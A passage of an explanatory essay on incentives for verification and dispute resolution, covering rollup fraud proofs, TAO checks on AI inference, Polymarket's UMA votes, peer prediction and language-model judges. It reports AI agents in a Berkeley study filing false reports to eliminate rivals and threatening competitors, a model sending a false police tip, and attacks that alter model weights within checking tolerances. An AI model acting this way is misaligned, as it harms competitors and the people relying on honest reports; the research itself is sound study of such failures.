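Raising the penalty tenfold, to 2,000, doesn't reduce attacks. Challengers respond by checking only 2.5% of the time, attackers still attack 1% of the time, and the share of results with an uncaught attack rises to 0.975%. Doubling the challenger's reward cuts the attack rate to 0.5%. A larger penalty on the accused reduces attacks here only if some of it goes to the accuser. Adding more challengers doesn't help either, because they share the reward. With an unlimited number of them, the expected number of attacks per result rises slightly, from 0.0100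 to 0.0115.

Li notes that optimistic systems nevertheless seem to work. One explanation is that many challengers have their own money on the network. If an uncaught attack would cost a challenger 900, the attack rate falls to 1/(100 + 900), or 0.1%. An exchange that already reruns every transaction for its own business may be able to check for fraud at almost no extra cost. Li objects that the system then depends on trusting such firms, and points out that Arbitrum, according to its documentation, relied on at least one validator behaving well. That is a weaker guarantee than one based on self-interest alone. Still, only one of the network's many watchers has to be honest, and nobody needs to know which one.

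### Paying people to check

A system can avoid relying on such watchers by planting faults. In the example, planting faults in another 0.9% of results brings the total to 1%, which is enough for checking to pay for itself. Truebit, an early design for outsourcing computations from Ethereum, occasionally requires the person doing the work to submit a wrong answer and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. These planted faults give a critic a reason to keep checking, whereas those described earlier were used to measure whether it had gone silent.

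Planted faults work only if checkers can't distinguish them from real ones, and the system has to correct any that they miss. The system also has to find money to reward checkers for catching planted faults, since there is no attacker whose forfeited bond can fund the reward. If two checkers examine every result and share the rewards, the required share of planted faults rises from 0.9% to 1.9%. In Li's model, planted attacks make it possible for challengers to always check and attackers to never attack, but users may pay for this through inflation if the network issues new currency to fund the rewards.

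Random audits cost less. If the system pays someone to check 5% of results, it spends 0.05 per result, and a cheater who gains 50 loses on average when the penalty is above 1,000. But 95% of the faults that do occur go unexamined, and some of these may be honest mistakes, which no penalty deters. Audits therefore suit a system that can tolerate an occasional bad result. A rollup may not be able to, since a single false result could cost its users everything they have on it.

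A third approach is to pay for proof that somebody has checked. *Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that pays "watchtowers" to rerun a rollup's transactions. Each watchtower combines a fingerprint of the complete calculation with its own private key to produce a number between 0 and 1. If the number is low enough, the watchtower wins a bounty and publishes its proof. A watchtower that skipped the work can't produce a valid number or use another watchtower's. Others can redo the calculation and challenge a false proof. If they are right, they earn a reward and the cheater loses its stake.

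| Remedy | Lowest cost per result | Results checked |
|---|---|---|
| Planting faults in 0.9% of results | 1.00, including 0.10 for real faults | All |
| Auditing at random | 0.05 | 5% |
| Paying for proof of checking | 1.00 per checker | All |

Planting faults costs the same as paying for proof because both must cover the full cost of checking every result. But with payment for proof, watchtowers earn money even when there are no faults, so nobody has to plant any. Sheng and colleagues showed that under their rules, if watchtowers act independently, the only stable outcome is that they all do the work. They tried the system on an Ethereum test network, with ten operators watching two rollups.

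Watchtowers that cooperate can defeat the scheme. One could rerun the transactions and sell the fingerprint to the others, or all of them could agree on a made-up one. Sheng and colleagues found that watchtowers tended to collude once the analysis allowed for it, so they added a reward for any member who secretly reports the group. Each member then has reason to expect that another will betray the group, which should keep it from forming.

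### Accusing oneself

The accuser and the accused can also be the same person. Suppose a cheater posts a false result with a bond of 200 and gains 50 if nobody challenges it, which happens half the time. If a successful accuser receives the whole bond, then when a challenge appears, the cheater can file the same accusation first under another name and recover the 200. Cheating then earns 25 on average and risks nothing. The scheme also works if an accomplice files the accusation or the cheater bribes the accuser to split the money.

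The remedy is to destroy, or "burn", part of the forfeited bond. If half is burned, the cheater recovers only 100 and loses 25 on average by cheating. In this example, at least a quarter of the bond must be burned to make cheating unprofitable.

But burning also reduces what honest accusers earn. In Li's model, the attack rate is c/t, so it rises from 0.67% to 1% when accusers are paid 100 of the 200 instead of 150. Burning everything would make self-accusation pointless but leave nobody with a financial reason to check. A designer should therefore burn only a little more than it takes to make cheating unprofitable.

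Arbitrum plans to send forfeited bonds to its treasury instead of burning them. The cheater loses the same amount either way, unless the cheater controls the treasury. The treasury would profit from convictions, which would be a concern if people made the rulings instead of a program.

Ethereum has moved in the opposite direction. Before the 2025 upgrade, a slashed 32-ether validator immediately lost 1 ether, of which 1/16 went to the proposer who reported it and the rest was destroyed. According to eth2book, this initial penalty was meant to make it costly for validators to slash themselves. Now the penalty and the reward are equal, so an operator who reports one of its own validators in a block it proposes gets the entire initial penalty back. Its remaining loss is mostly the 0.057 ether for missed duties. This may do little harm, since Edgington doubts that validators gain anything by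 slashing themselves under Ethereum's current design. But equal penalties and rewards would be a serious mistake in a system where a false result could be worth millions.

### Disputes about what a neural network computed

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of dispute to AI. A customer pays a provider to run a particular AI model, but the provider may secretly run a smaller one to save money. Under TAO, the provider posts a bond and fingerprints of the model, input and output. A challenger who reruns the model and gets a different output can post their own bond and start a dispute.

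Two honest runs can also give different outputs. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In the 32-bit format that TAO uses, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics chips split long sums into parts and add them in whatever order is fastest, which varies from one chip to another. A rule that required identical results would therefore punish honest providers.

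TAO instead allows a tolerance for each operation in the model. An honest provider can lose its bond if the tolerance is too tight (a false positive), and a cheater can hide changes within a tolerance that is too loose (a false negative).

Yao and colleagues use two kinds of tolerance. The first comes from a mathematical limit on rounding errors. In a sum of 4,096 numbers, the error can't exceed about 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. If rounding errors are random and tend to cancel, it almost always stays below about 0.0015%. For the second, they ran each model on four types of graphics chip with 50 inputs, measured how far the results differed at each operation, and tripled the differences as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the mathematical limits.

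In a dispute, the provider divides the model's 1,000 to 5,000 operations into groups. The challenger picks the first group whose output differs by more than the measured tolerance, and they repeat this until one operation remains. Dividing in two each time took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computing as running the model once. If the provider's answer for the last operation falls outside the mathematical limit, the provider automatically loses. If it falls inside, the program can't rule out an honest rounding error, so a committee reruns the operation and votes, using the measured tolerance. These cases depend on most committee members being honest.

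### How well the tolerances worked

Yao and colleagues tested whether a provider who knew all the tolerances could change a model's answer without exceeding them. They used an optimization procedure to make tiny changes to the numbers inside BERT-large (text classification), ResNet-152 (image classification) and Qwen3-8B (next-word prediction). The table gives the highest success rate for each model among five groups of target answers, ranging from those the model had nearly chosen to those it had assigned a low probability.

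| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematical, assuming random rounding errors | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Mathematical, worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The measured tolerance stopped every attack, even when the researchers made it up to three times as loose. It produced no false positives in 1,000 honest runs, but that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. A service handling a million requests a day could then see up to 3,000 honest results fail the test daily. New chips or software could push honest results outside the tolerance, and Yao and colleagues expect to remeasure it when providers adopt them. The attacks all used one procedure, so a better one might succeed.

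False positives also affect how large the provider's penalty must be. Let d be the chance that cheating leads to a penalty, and e the chance that an honest run does. The penalty has to exceed

(saving from cheating)/(d − e).

Suppose an honest run costs 1.00 and a smaller model costs 0.40, so cheating saves 0.60. If the system checks 5% of runs and almost never misses a cheater, the penalty must be at least 12 with no false positives, and at least 30 if the false positive rate e is 3% of all runs. If 3% is instead the error rate among checked runs, the required penalty is about 12.4, because an honest provider faces no risk when nobody checks.

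A penalty of 12 deters cheating only if someone runs the checks. Yao and colleagues set the rewards so that a challenger profits when the provider is guilty, but the challenger has to rerun the model to find out. If one run in 1,000 is dishonest and a successful challenger receives half of the penalty, the penalty would have to be about 2,000 times the cost of a run for a volunteer who checks runs at random to break even. The verifier's dilemma therefore applies to TAO's volunteers too, and most of the deterrence has to come from its random audits, which users fund through fees.

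Auditors may also be lazy. TAO pays them a fee if they find the provider honest and a share of the penalty if they don't. An auditor who votes "honest" without rerunning anything collects the fee, and if the share is larger than the fee, a dishonest majority gains by convicting every provider. Paying for proof of checking, as Sheng and colleagues do, would be difficult here because their proofs require everyone who does the work to get exactly the same fingerprint, and rounding differences between chips would change it.

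Challengers also need access to the model's weights, so TAO suits open models, or closed models whose owners let an authorized checker rerun them.

Even a perfect check would prove only which computation the provider ran, not whether the model's answer was true or its conduct acceptable. If such a system had covered Claude Haiku 4.5 when it sent its tip to the Philadelphia police, a rerun could have confirmed that this model had produced the text from those instructions, and the operator would have kept its bond. Finding out that the tip was false required knowing whether the model had seen anyone. Rerunning the computations also couldn't establish whether two AI agents are secretly fixing prices, since each step may be correct. When code can't settle a charge, people have to, and some blockchain systems leave the decision to a vote.

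## UMA and Polymarket: disputes decided by token vote

Polymarket is an exchange for bets on world events, where users buy shares that pay $1 if their side is right and nothing if it is wrong. A program can't settle some of these bets, such as whether Ukraine's president wore a suit, so Polymarket uses UMA, a service whose token holders vote on disputed outcomes. Judging whether an AI system's answer is misleading is similar, because a program can't settle that either.

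### From proposal to vote

Once an event is over, a proposer states the outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, according to Polymarket's *Resolution*. For the next two hours, anyone who thinks the stated outcome is wrong can dispute it by posting the same amount. The disputer is the accuser here. If nobody disputes the outcome, it stands. A first dispute starts a new round of proposals. A second leads to a day or two of debate in UMA's online chat channels, followed by a vote. The winner gets the bond back plus half of the loser's. The whole process takes four to six days.

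Voters lock up UMA tokens, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens locked. They submit their votes in scrambled form and reveal them later, so that nobody can copy the others. An outcome needs 65% of the locked tokens to win. According to UMA, anyone who votes for a losing outcome or misses the vote loses about 0.1% of their stake, which goes to those who voted with the majority. In April 2026, votes settled 230 contracts, according to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*. If each contract needed a separate vote, a token holder who missed them all would have lost about 21% of their stake that month.

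A disputer who risks $750 to gain $375 breaks even with a 67% chance of winning. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process* puts the gain at $250, which would raise the threshold to 75%. Proposers need to be much surer because their usual reward, according to the guide, is $5. If others dispute every wrong proposal, a proposer risking $750 must be right more than 99.3% of the time (750/755) to profit.

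Most disputes are about easy questions. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards* says that over 80% end with a ruling that the proposal came too early, for example because a game was still being played. The disputer wins these disputes. At an 80% success rate, disputing earns an average of $150, or $50 if the guide's lower figure is right.

### Who may propose, and how often others object

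Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes in 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025, or 1.0%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.5% for UMA as a whole. But the number of disputes has grown quickly. Polymarket had more than 1,150 from January to mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026).

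Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals in a given market to a list of approved accounts, though it tells users that anyone can propose an outcome. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Newcomers can build a record in markets that don't use the list. Anyone can still dispute a proposal, as UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) emphasizes, so the system screens proposers but not disputers.

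UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the mix of markets may also have changed. Nechepurenko also found a lower dispute rate on the newer contracts that allow such a list. Disputers challenged 144 of 55,132 first proposals there, or 0.26%, compared with 2.6% on one of the older versions. A 95% accuracy requirement is also much weaker than the bond. A proposer who was right 96% of the time would stay on the list while losing an average of about $25 per proposal, if others caught every mistake.

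### Contested rulings

In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would sign a mineral deal with President Trump. It resolved to "Yes" although no agreement existed. One wallet cast about 25% of the votes, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Polymarket called the incident "unprecedented" but refused to refund the losers.

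A quarter of the votes is not enough to win, so other voters must have voted the same way. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025), a survey of the field, suggests that voters may do this because they are afraid to vote for the truth if a large holder visibly backs the wrong outcome early. UMA hides votes until the reveal, but a large holder can still announce a position during the debate.

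The vote was far more lopsided in June 2026, in an $85 million market on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 but disclosed the sale only on June 1. That day, Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. Traders had twice challenged a "No" outcome, but 98.6% of the voting power then supported it, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

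Polymarket published the decisive sentence after the deadline, when traders had already placed their bets. This weakens a possible defense of the ruling, that voters had to apply the rules as Polymarket had written them. Nechepurenko found that such clarifications usually come sooner, with 83% published before the first proposal. A trader who challenged "No" because the sale had taken place was right about the event but lost the dispute.

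A third dispute was about what counts as a suit. In mid-2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and more than $200 million had been traded on whether he would wear a suit. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that disputers challenged both "Yes" and "No" before the voters chose "No". Angry traders blamed a few powerful token holders, but Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, denied any manipulation.

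### Judges with bets of their own

Voting power is concentrated. The survey of the field found that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held more than 65%. The top five could therefore block any outcome, and the top 13 could decide one.

Many voters also bet. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Barron's (2026) found a much higher share. In 36 of 50 randomly sampled votes, some voters had live bets on the market, and they always voted for the side they had bet on. That doesn't prove that the bets swayed them, since somebody who believes "Yes" is right would both bet on it and vote for it, but losing traders can't tell which votes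 were swayed by bets.

UMA's defense is that corrupting a vote would cost more than it could earn, but the penalty for a losing vote is too small to ensure this by itself. A voter with $1 million in tokens loses about $1,000 for ending up in the minority. If that voter has bet $50,000 on a false outcome, voting for it is profitable whenever the vote raises its chance of winning by more than two percentage points. If the false outcome wins, the voter pays no penalty.

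The deterrent has to come mostly from the tokens' value, which might collapse if people stopped trusting the votes. That risk should worry large holders more than small ones. But according to the survey, a lower token price also makes the next attack cheaper.

UMA's main rule change after the Ukraine case was a list of approved proposers. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), which proposed the list, left disputes to UMA's token holders, as before. The change reduces the number of votes but doesn't address who votes or what they have bet. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit in July 2026 alleged that the process is open to manipulation.

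### What a doubtful vote does to an honest challenger

A disputer has to predict how voters will decide, as well as judge whether the proposal is wrong. Suppose voters uphold 10% of mistaken challenges. The table shows how sure a disputer must be that the proposal is wrong for a challenge to be profitable on average, depending on the share of correct challenges that voters uphold.

| Correct challenges upheld | Needed if winning earns $375 | Needed if winning earns $250 |
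|---|---|---|
| 95% | 67% | 76% |
| 90% | 71% | 81% |
| 80% | 81% | 93% |
| 70% | 94% | Never pays |
| 60% | Never pays | Never pays |

If voters reject four in ten correct challenges, even a disputer with complete proof loses money on average. Wrong rejections are probably more common when a proposal suits the largest voters. Honest disputers could still safely challenge an obviously premature proposal, but they would avoid the cases where the system most needs them.

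The table leaves out people who have bets on the outcome. Suppose a trader holds 50,000 shares that are worth $50,000 if the challenge succeeds and nothing otherwise. Challenging is then profitable on average if the chance of winning is above about 1.5%, or 750/(750 + 375 + 50,000). This keeps the system working when the voters are unreliable, because traders with honest grievances will still bring them, but it also means that the bond hardly deters dishonest challenges from traders.

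A larger bond would restrain them, and OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a UMA contract that lets the bond vary between requests. But a bond of 1% of the trading volume in the Strategy market would have been $850,000, which very few honest challengers could have raised.

### Paying judges to agree

UMA's system relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If voters can't communicate and all want their votes to match, the truth is the obvious answer to choose. UMA can therefore reward voters for agreeing with the majority even though it has no independent record of the right answers.

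Judges who are paid to agree can earn more by not reading what they judge. Suppose two judges each read an AI system's answer and decide whether it is misleading. Half of all answers are misleading, and each judge is independently right 80% of the time. Each earns $1 if they agree and loses $1 if they don't. Honest judges agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so they earn an average of 36 cents each. If both say "fine" every time without reading anything, they always agree and earn $1 each.

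It gets worse when faults are rare. Suppose only one answer in ten is misleading. A judge who thinks an answer is misleading is then right only 31% of the time, because most such impressions are errors. The chance that the other judge has the same impression is

0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38.

Saying "misleading" therefore loses 23 cents on average, and saying "fine" gains 23 cents. A judge who notices a fault earns more by not reporting it, even if the other judge is honest and nobody has colluded.

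UMA voters with few tokens have even less reason to look into a case. A voter with $1,000 in tokens loses about $1 for a wrong vote, far less than half an hour of research is worth. It is easier to find a signal that everyone else will follow, and Polymarket's clarifications are ideal for this. *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* describes a market on whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would be released by May 8. After Polymarket added a clarification, the outcome flipped from "Yes" to "No", and several voters gave the clarification as their only reason.

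So a 98.6% majority is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the voters may have studied the case and reached the same conclusion, or they may have voted for the side they knew would win. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that in a market on a "permanent" peace deal between the United States and Iran, more than 99% of the voting power backed "Yes" while voting was still open. Critics pointed out that the agreement included only a 60-day ceasefire. The market later resolved to "Yes", and some bettors threatened to sue, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*.

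### Paying for what a report predicts

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better payment rule, called peer prediction, for settings such as product reviews, where nobody can check whether a reviewer is honest. It treats each report as a forecast of another person's report and pays for the forecast according to a proper scoring rule.

In the example with one misleading answer in ten, a judge who finds an answer misleading should expect the other judge to say "misleading" with a probability of 38.5%. A judge who finds it fine should expect this with a probability of 21.6%. The designer can work out both numbers in advance. When a judge reports "misleading", the designer enters a forecast of 38.5% on the judge's behalf, and when the judge reports "fine", a forecast of 21.6%. The quadratic rule from earlier, on a 100-point scale, then gives these payments:

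| Judge's report | Other judge says "misleading" | Other judge says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| "Misleading" | +62.1 | −14.8 |
| "Fine" | +38.6 | −4.7 |

If the other judge is honest, a judge who sees a fault now expects 14.8 points for reporting it and 12.0 for hiding it. A judge who sees none expects 4.7 points for saying so and 1.8 for inventing one. Honesty earns more points in both cases. The rule works because it gives a large reward for matching on the rarer report, so a judge who sees a fault no longer loses by reporting it.

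But the designer has to know how common faults are and how good the judges are. With the numbers above, judges report honestly only if between about 5% and 45% of answers are actually misleading. If 2% are, a judge who sees a fault expects the other judge to agree only 25% of the time. That is closer to the forecast attached to "fine", so the judge says "fine". If half are misleading, judges say "misleading" whatever they see. If the system being judged became more honest over time, the share of misleading answers could fall below 5% without anyone noticing, since the designer sees only the judges' reports.

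The rule also doesn't stop collusion. If both judges always say "misleading", each earns 62.1 points per answer, compared with an average of 7.3 for honest judging. The designer can change which kind of collusion earns the most points. For example, adding 100 points whenever the other judge says "fine" doesn't affect an honest judge's choice, because neither judge controls the other's report. Honest judges would then earn about 81 points on average, while judges who always said "misleading" would still earn 62.1 and judges who always said "fine" would earn 95.

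In *It Takes Two* (2024), Zishuo Zhao, Xi Chen and Yuan Zhou try to relax some of these assumptions. They apply peer prediction to the verifier's dilemma described earlier, aiming to get verifiers to do the work even though nobody has the true answer to compare with their reports. Their payments are meant to keep honest checking worthwhile when verifiers make mistakes, when some of them are malicious, and when the designer's estimate of the fault rate is somewhat off. Tolerating some malicious verifiers among honest ones is useful, but it doesn't mean the design can withstand a group in which everyone coordinates.

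An earlier design by Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan of the University of Nottingham, with Joseph Halpern and Ian Kash, gives agents an incentive to look for violations. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), agents pay tokens to use a shared service and can earn tokens by monitoring others. These fees fund the monitoring instead of fines, because an agent facing a fine could leave and return under another name. Depending on the setting, the design eliminates violations or makes them as rare as the designer wants.

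As with forfeited bonds, agents could profit by accusing themselves under another name. Suppose using the service costs one token and one use in 20 breaks a rule. The fees could then fund a reward of 20 tokens for each violation found, and an agent that reported itself would gain 19. If the system instead picks the monitor at random from 1,000 agents, the same trick earns only 0.02 tokens on average for a fee of one. Random selection makes the trick unprofitable for an agent with one account, but an agent that controlled 100 of the 1,000 accounts would still profit on average. Somebody must also be able to confirm reported violations, or a monitor could invent them to collect the reward.

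### When the judges are language models

An AI system can take part in such a scheme as a proposer or as a judge. UMA has built one, the Optimistic Truth Bot, and published two articles about it in mid-2025. A proposer can operate with very little evidence of skill if nobody objects, but when people do, the bond means it must be very accurate to avoid losing money. If its errors were disputed, a bot that was right 98% of the time would on average earn $4.90 per proposal in rewards and lose $15 in bonds. It would do better to skip the markets it was unsure about.

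Wen and colleagues tested five language models as judges on 259 disputed markets that had since been resolved. They told the models to search the web only for information from before UMA's decision. Each model judged every case three times, and its majority answer counted. The last column of the table, calculated from the published totals, shows the smallest possible number of cases in which a model gave the same answer all three times but UMA decided differently.

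| Model | Matched UMA | All three runs agreed | Unanimous against UMA, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% | 0 |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% | 0 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% | 38 |

UMA's rulings can be wrong, as the Strategy market shows, so a model that matches them isn't necessarily right. Many of the cases may also have been easy, if most disputes were about premature proposals. And since the time limit was only an instruction, a model might have found the final result. Newer models would probably do better. Still, the test suggests that a model could handle much of the routine work in minutes instead of days, without having a bet on the outcome.

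The models were much worse at predicting which markets people would dispute. Given the rules of 549 disputed markets and as many undisputed ones, the best model got 57% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from unclear or changing events rather than the wording of the rules. A designer therefore can't easily identify the difficult cases beforehand and send only those to people.

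AI judges could instead settle the ordinary cases and pass the hard ones to people, an approach that *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* models on UMA's own two stages. But hard cases are difficult to recognize, and disagreement between runs of the same model is a poor signal. If Qwen Max had referred every case in which its runs disagreed, people would have reviewed ten cases, and at least 18 of its 28 disagreements with UMA would have gone unreviewed because its runs were unanimous. With GPT-4o Search Preview, people would have reviewed 36 cases and missed at least 38 disagreements with UMA.

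That happens because copies of one model make similar mistakes. If five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. If the five are copies that always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. Under a rule that pays for agreement, they would collect the full reward for every wrong verdict. Using models from different developers should help, but only as far as their mistakes differ, and models that search the web may all rely on the same misleading article.

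Shared weights also undermine peer prediction, which guarantees that no judge gains by changing its reports while the others stay honest. A person can change their reports alone, but when a developer trains a model on these payments, every copy changes at once. Under the table of payments above, identical copies would average about 13 points by reporting what they saw and 62 by always saying "misleading". Training would push them toward the higher score, and they could end up accusing everything without planning it or exchanging messages.

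The designer can counter this by checking some of the verdicts against a known answer. In the example where two judges earn $1 for agreeing and half of all answers are misleading, suppose the designer checks 5% of cases and pays for accuracy on those instead. Honest work then earns more than always saying "fine" only if the payment on a checked case is more than 20 times the payment for agreement. If the judges are identical copies, they agree whatever they say, so the payments for agreement don't favor any answer, and even a small payment for being right on the checked cases is enough to favor honest work. But the checks are then the only incentive, and the copies learn to be accurate only about the kinds of cases that somebody can check.

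## AI agents that file false reports against rivals

The code critics described earlier had nothing to gain from harming the systems they checked. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, published in July 2026, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, had AI agents compete and let them report each other for breaking rules. Some agents used the reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to.

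### Three competitions

Ye and Steinhardt ran three simulations of 15 rounds each. In the first, 16 to 64 agents wrote social media posts to advertise a product, and 64 simulated users voted for their favorite post. In the second, the agents were rival chatbots. Each round, pairs of them answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished in a lake that started with 3,000 fish. The fish multiplied between rounds, but the fishery closed for good if fewer than 100 remained.

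Each simulation had rules, such as a ban on deceptive ads. Agents could report any competitor and give a reason. At first, the simulation immediately removed every reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

Half of the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and made the matching good agents by fine-tuning on good advice and secure code. They made other bad agents with prompts alone. One prompt told the agent to win at all costs, a second also hinted that it could get competitors removed, and a third explicitly told it to use reports to get them removed.

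The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, despite instructions to follow them. In marketing and among the chatbots, a much larger share of their reports was false, and the simulation removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One agent explained a report by writing that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened competitors or urged other agents to report a third agent.

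### Signs of strategy

In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, which Ye and Steinhardt see as a sign of strategy. In the other two simulations, removing any competitor frees up votes, whether or not that competitor broke a rule. A fishing agent gains most by removing whoever takes too many fish, who is usually breaking the rules. If fine-tuning had only made the agents careless, they should have filed false reports about fishing too. Agents prompted to win at all costs did file false reports in the fishing simulation, and their reports removed most of the participants within three rounds.

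Other explanations are possible. Fishing agents could see how much everyone had caught, and overfishing is easier to spot than a deceptive ad. The researchers' automatic judge also found that about 31% of marketing agents, 56% of chatbots and 55% of fishing agents committed violations over a whole run. A random accusation was therefore more likely to be right in fishing than in marketing, though no more likely than among the chatbots. Finally, a single sentence in the chatbots' instructions reminded them to think about their place on the leaderboard and about whether to report their opponent, which may have suggested that the two were connected.

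But the good agents got the same reminder and evidence, and they rarely filed false reports. Some bad agents also wrote down their motive, so at least part of the abuse was probably strategic. Agents built on a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly. The share of false reports did not rise with the number of competitors, so the agents either abused the system whenever they could or were not sophisticated enough to adjust to stronger competition.

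### Five ways to handle a report

The first of five schemes removes every reported agent. In the second, Checked, a very small language model reads the accuser's reason and what the accused agent did in the last three rounds. The simulation removes the accused only if this model finds a clear violation. A false accuser faces no penalty and can try again in the next round.

Backfire adds a penalty. If the check fails, the simulation removes the accuser.

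In RepVote, an accuser puts its reputation at stake instead of its place in the competition. If v of its past reports were valid and f were false, its reputation is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the accuser's reputation to a running total against the accused, and the small model checks the accused once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but an accuser with a lower reputation needs reports from others or has to report the same agent again.

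EscRepVote makes each false report cost more than the last. The first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine, so the reputation becomes

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2).

The table shows what happens to an accuser with no valid reports. The last column gives the number of valid reports the accuser would need to return to 0.67.

| False reports | Reputation, RepVote | Reputation, EscRepVote | Valid reports needed, EscRepVote |
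|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 36 |

The escalation in EscRepVote is meant to stop accusers from hiding lies among true reports. Under RepVote, an accuser that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false and still have a newcomer's reputation. That limit would fall to 42 if every false report counted as three, and it falls to nine under EscRepVote.

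### How the schemes compared

Ye and Steinhardt scored each scheme by how much faster it removed rule-breakers than rule-abiding agents. A score of 1 means the scheme did no better than chance. The table shows the scores with fine-tuned bad agents and with those prompted to abuse the reports.

| Setting | Every report | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
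| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Marketing, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire had the best score in five of the six settings in which the prompt hinted at abuse or demanded it. But it also had the worst score of all, 0.72, meaning it removed rule-abiding agents faster than rule-breaking ones. Backfire removes a good agent for a single mistaken report, or for a correct report that the small model wrongly rejects. An agent that never reports anything avoids this penalty.

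EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and always did better than chance. It never removes an accuser for a false report, so honest mistakes do less damage. In eight settings it also needed less checking than Checked, because reports from accusers with poor records often didn't trigger a check. Ye and Steinhardt therefore recommend it to designers who don't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

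These rankings are less certain than they look. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the first marketing setting with half as many runs, EscRepVote scored 3.40 instead of 2.76. The score also doesn't show how many rule-breakers remain. A scheme that steadily removed 4% of the rule-breakers and 1% of the others would score 4, while one that removed 90% of the rule-breakers and 30% of the others would score 3. EscRepVote was slower than other schemes in some settings, so more rule-breakers may have stayed active.

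The small model that checked reports had access only to agents' actions, while the judge that later decided who had broken the rules also had access to their reasoning. That judge missed about a quarter of the marketing violators that a stronger model found, so some reports counted as false may have been right. The simulations also didn't let a removed agent return under a new name.

### Removing liars without deterring them

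Backfire's penalty should have deterred almost any selfish agent that knew about it. In a marketing simulation with 16 agents, the average agent gets four votes a round. Removing one competitor raises this to about 4.27. With ten rounds left, a successful false report gains the agent about 2.7 votes, while a failed one loses it 40. Lying benefits the agent on average only if the check accepts more than 94% of false reports.

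But the agents were told only that a report could get its target banned, not that false accusers could be penalized, and they never learned why another agent had disappeared. Backfire therefore got its high scores mainly by removing agents after they had lied. The experiment shows how well the penalties filter out false accusers, but not how AI agents would behave if they knew about the penalties.

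Some evidence suggests that knowing the penalty would help. In Yu's experiment, mentioned at the beginning, AI merchants invented product features when lying carried no penalty, but held back when lying lost them sales and a routine made them reflect on the loss.

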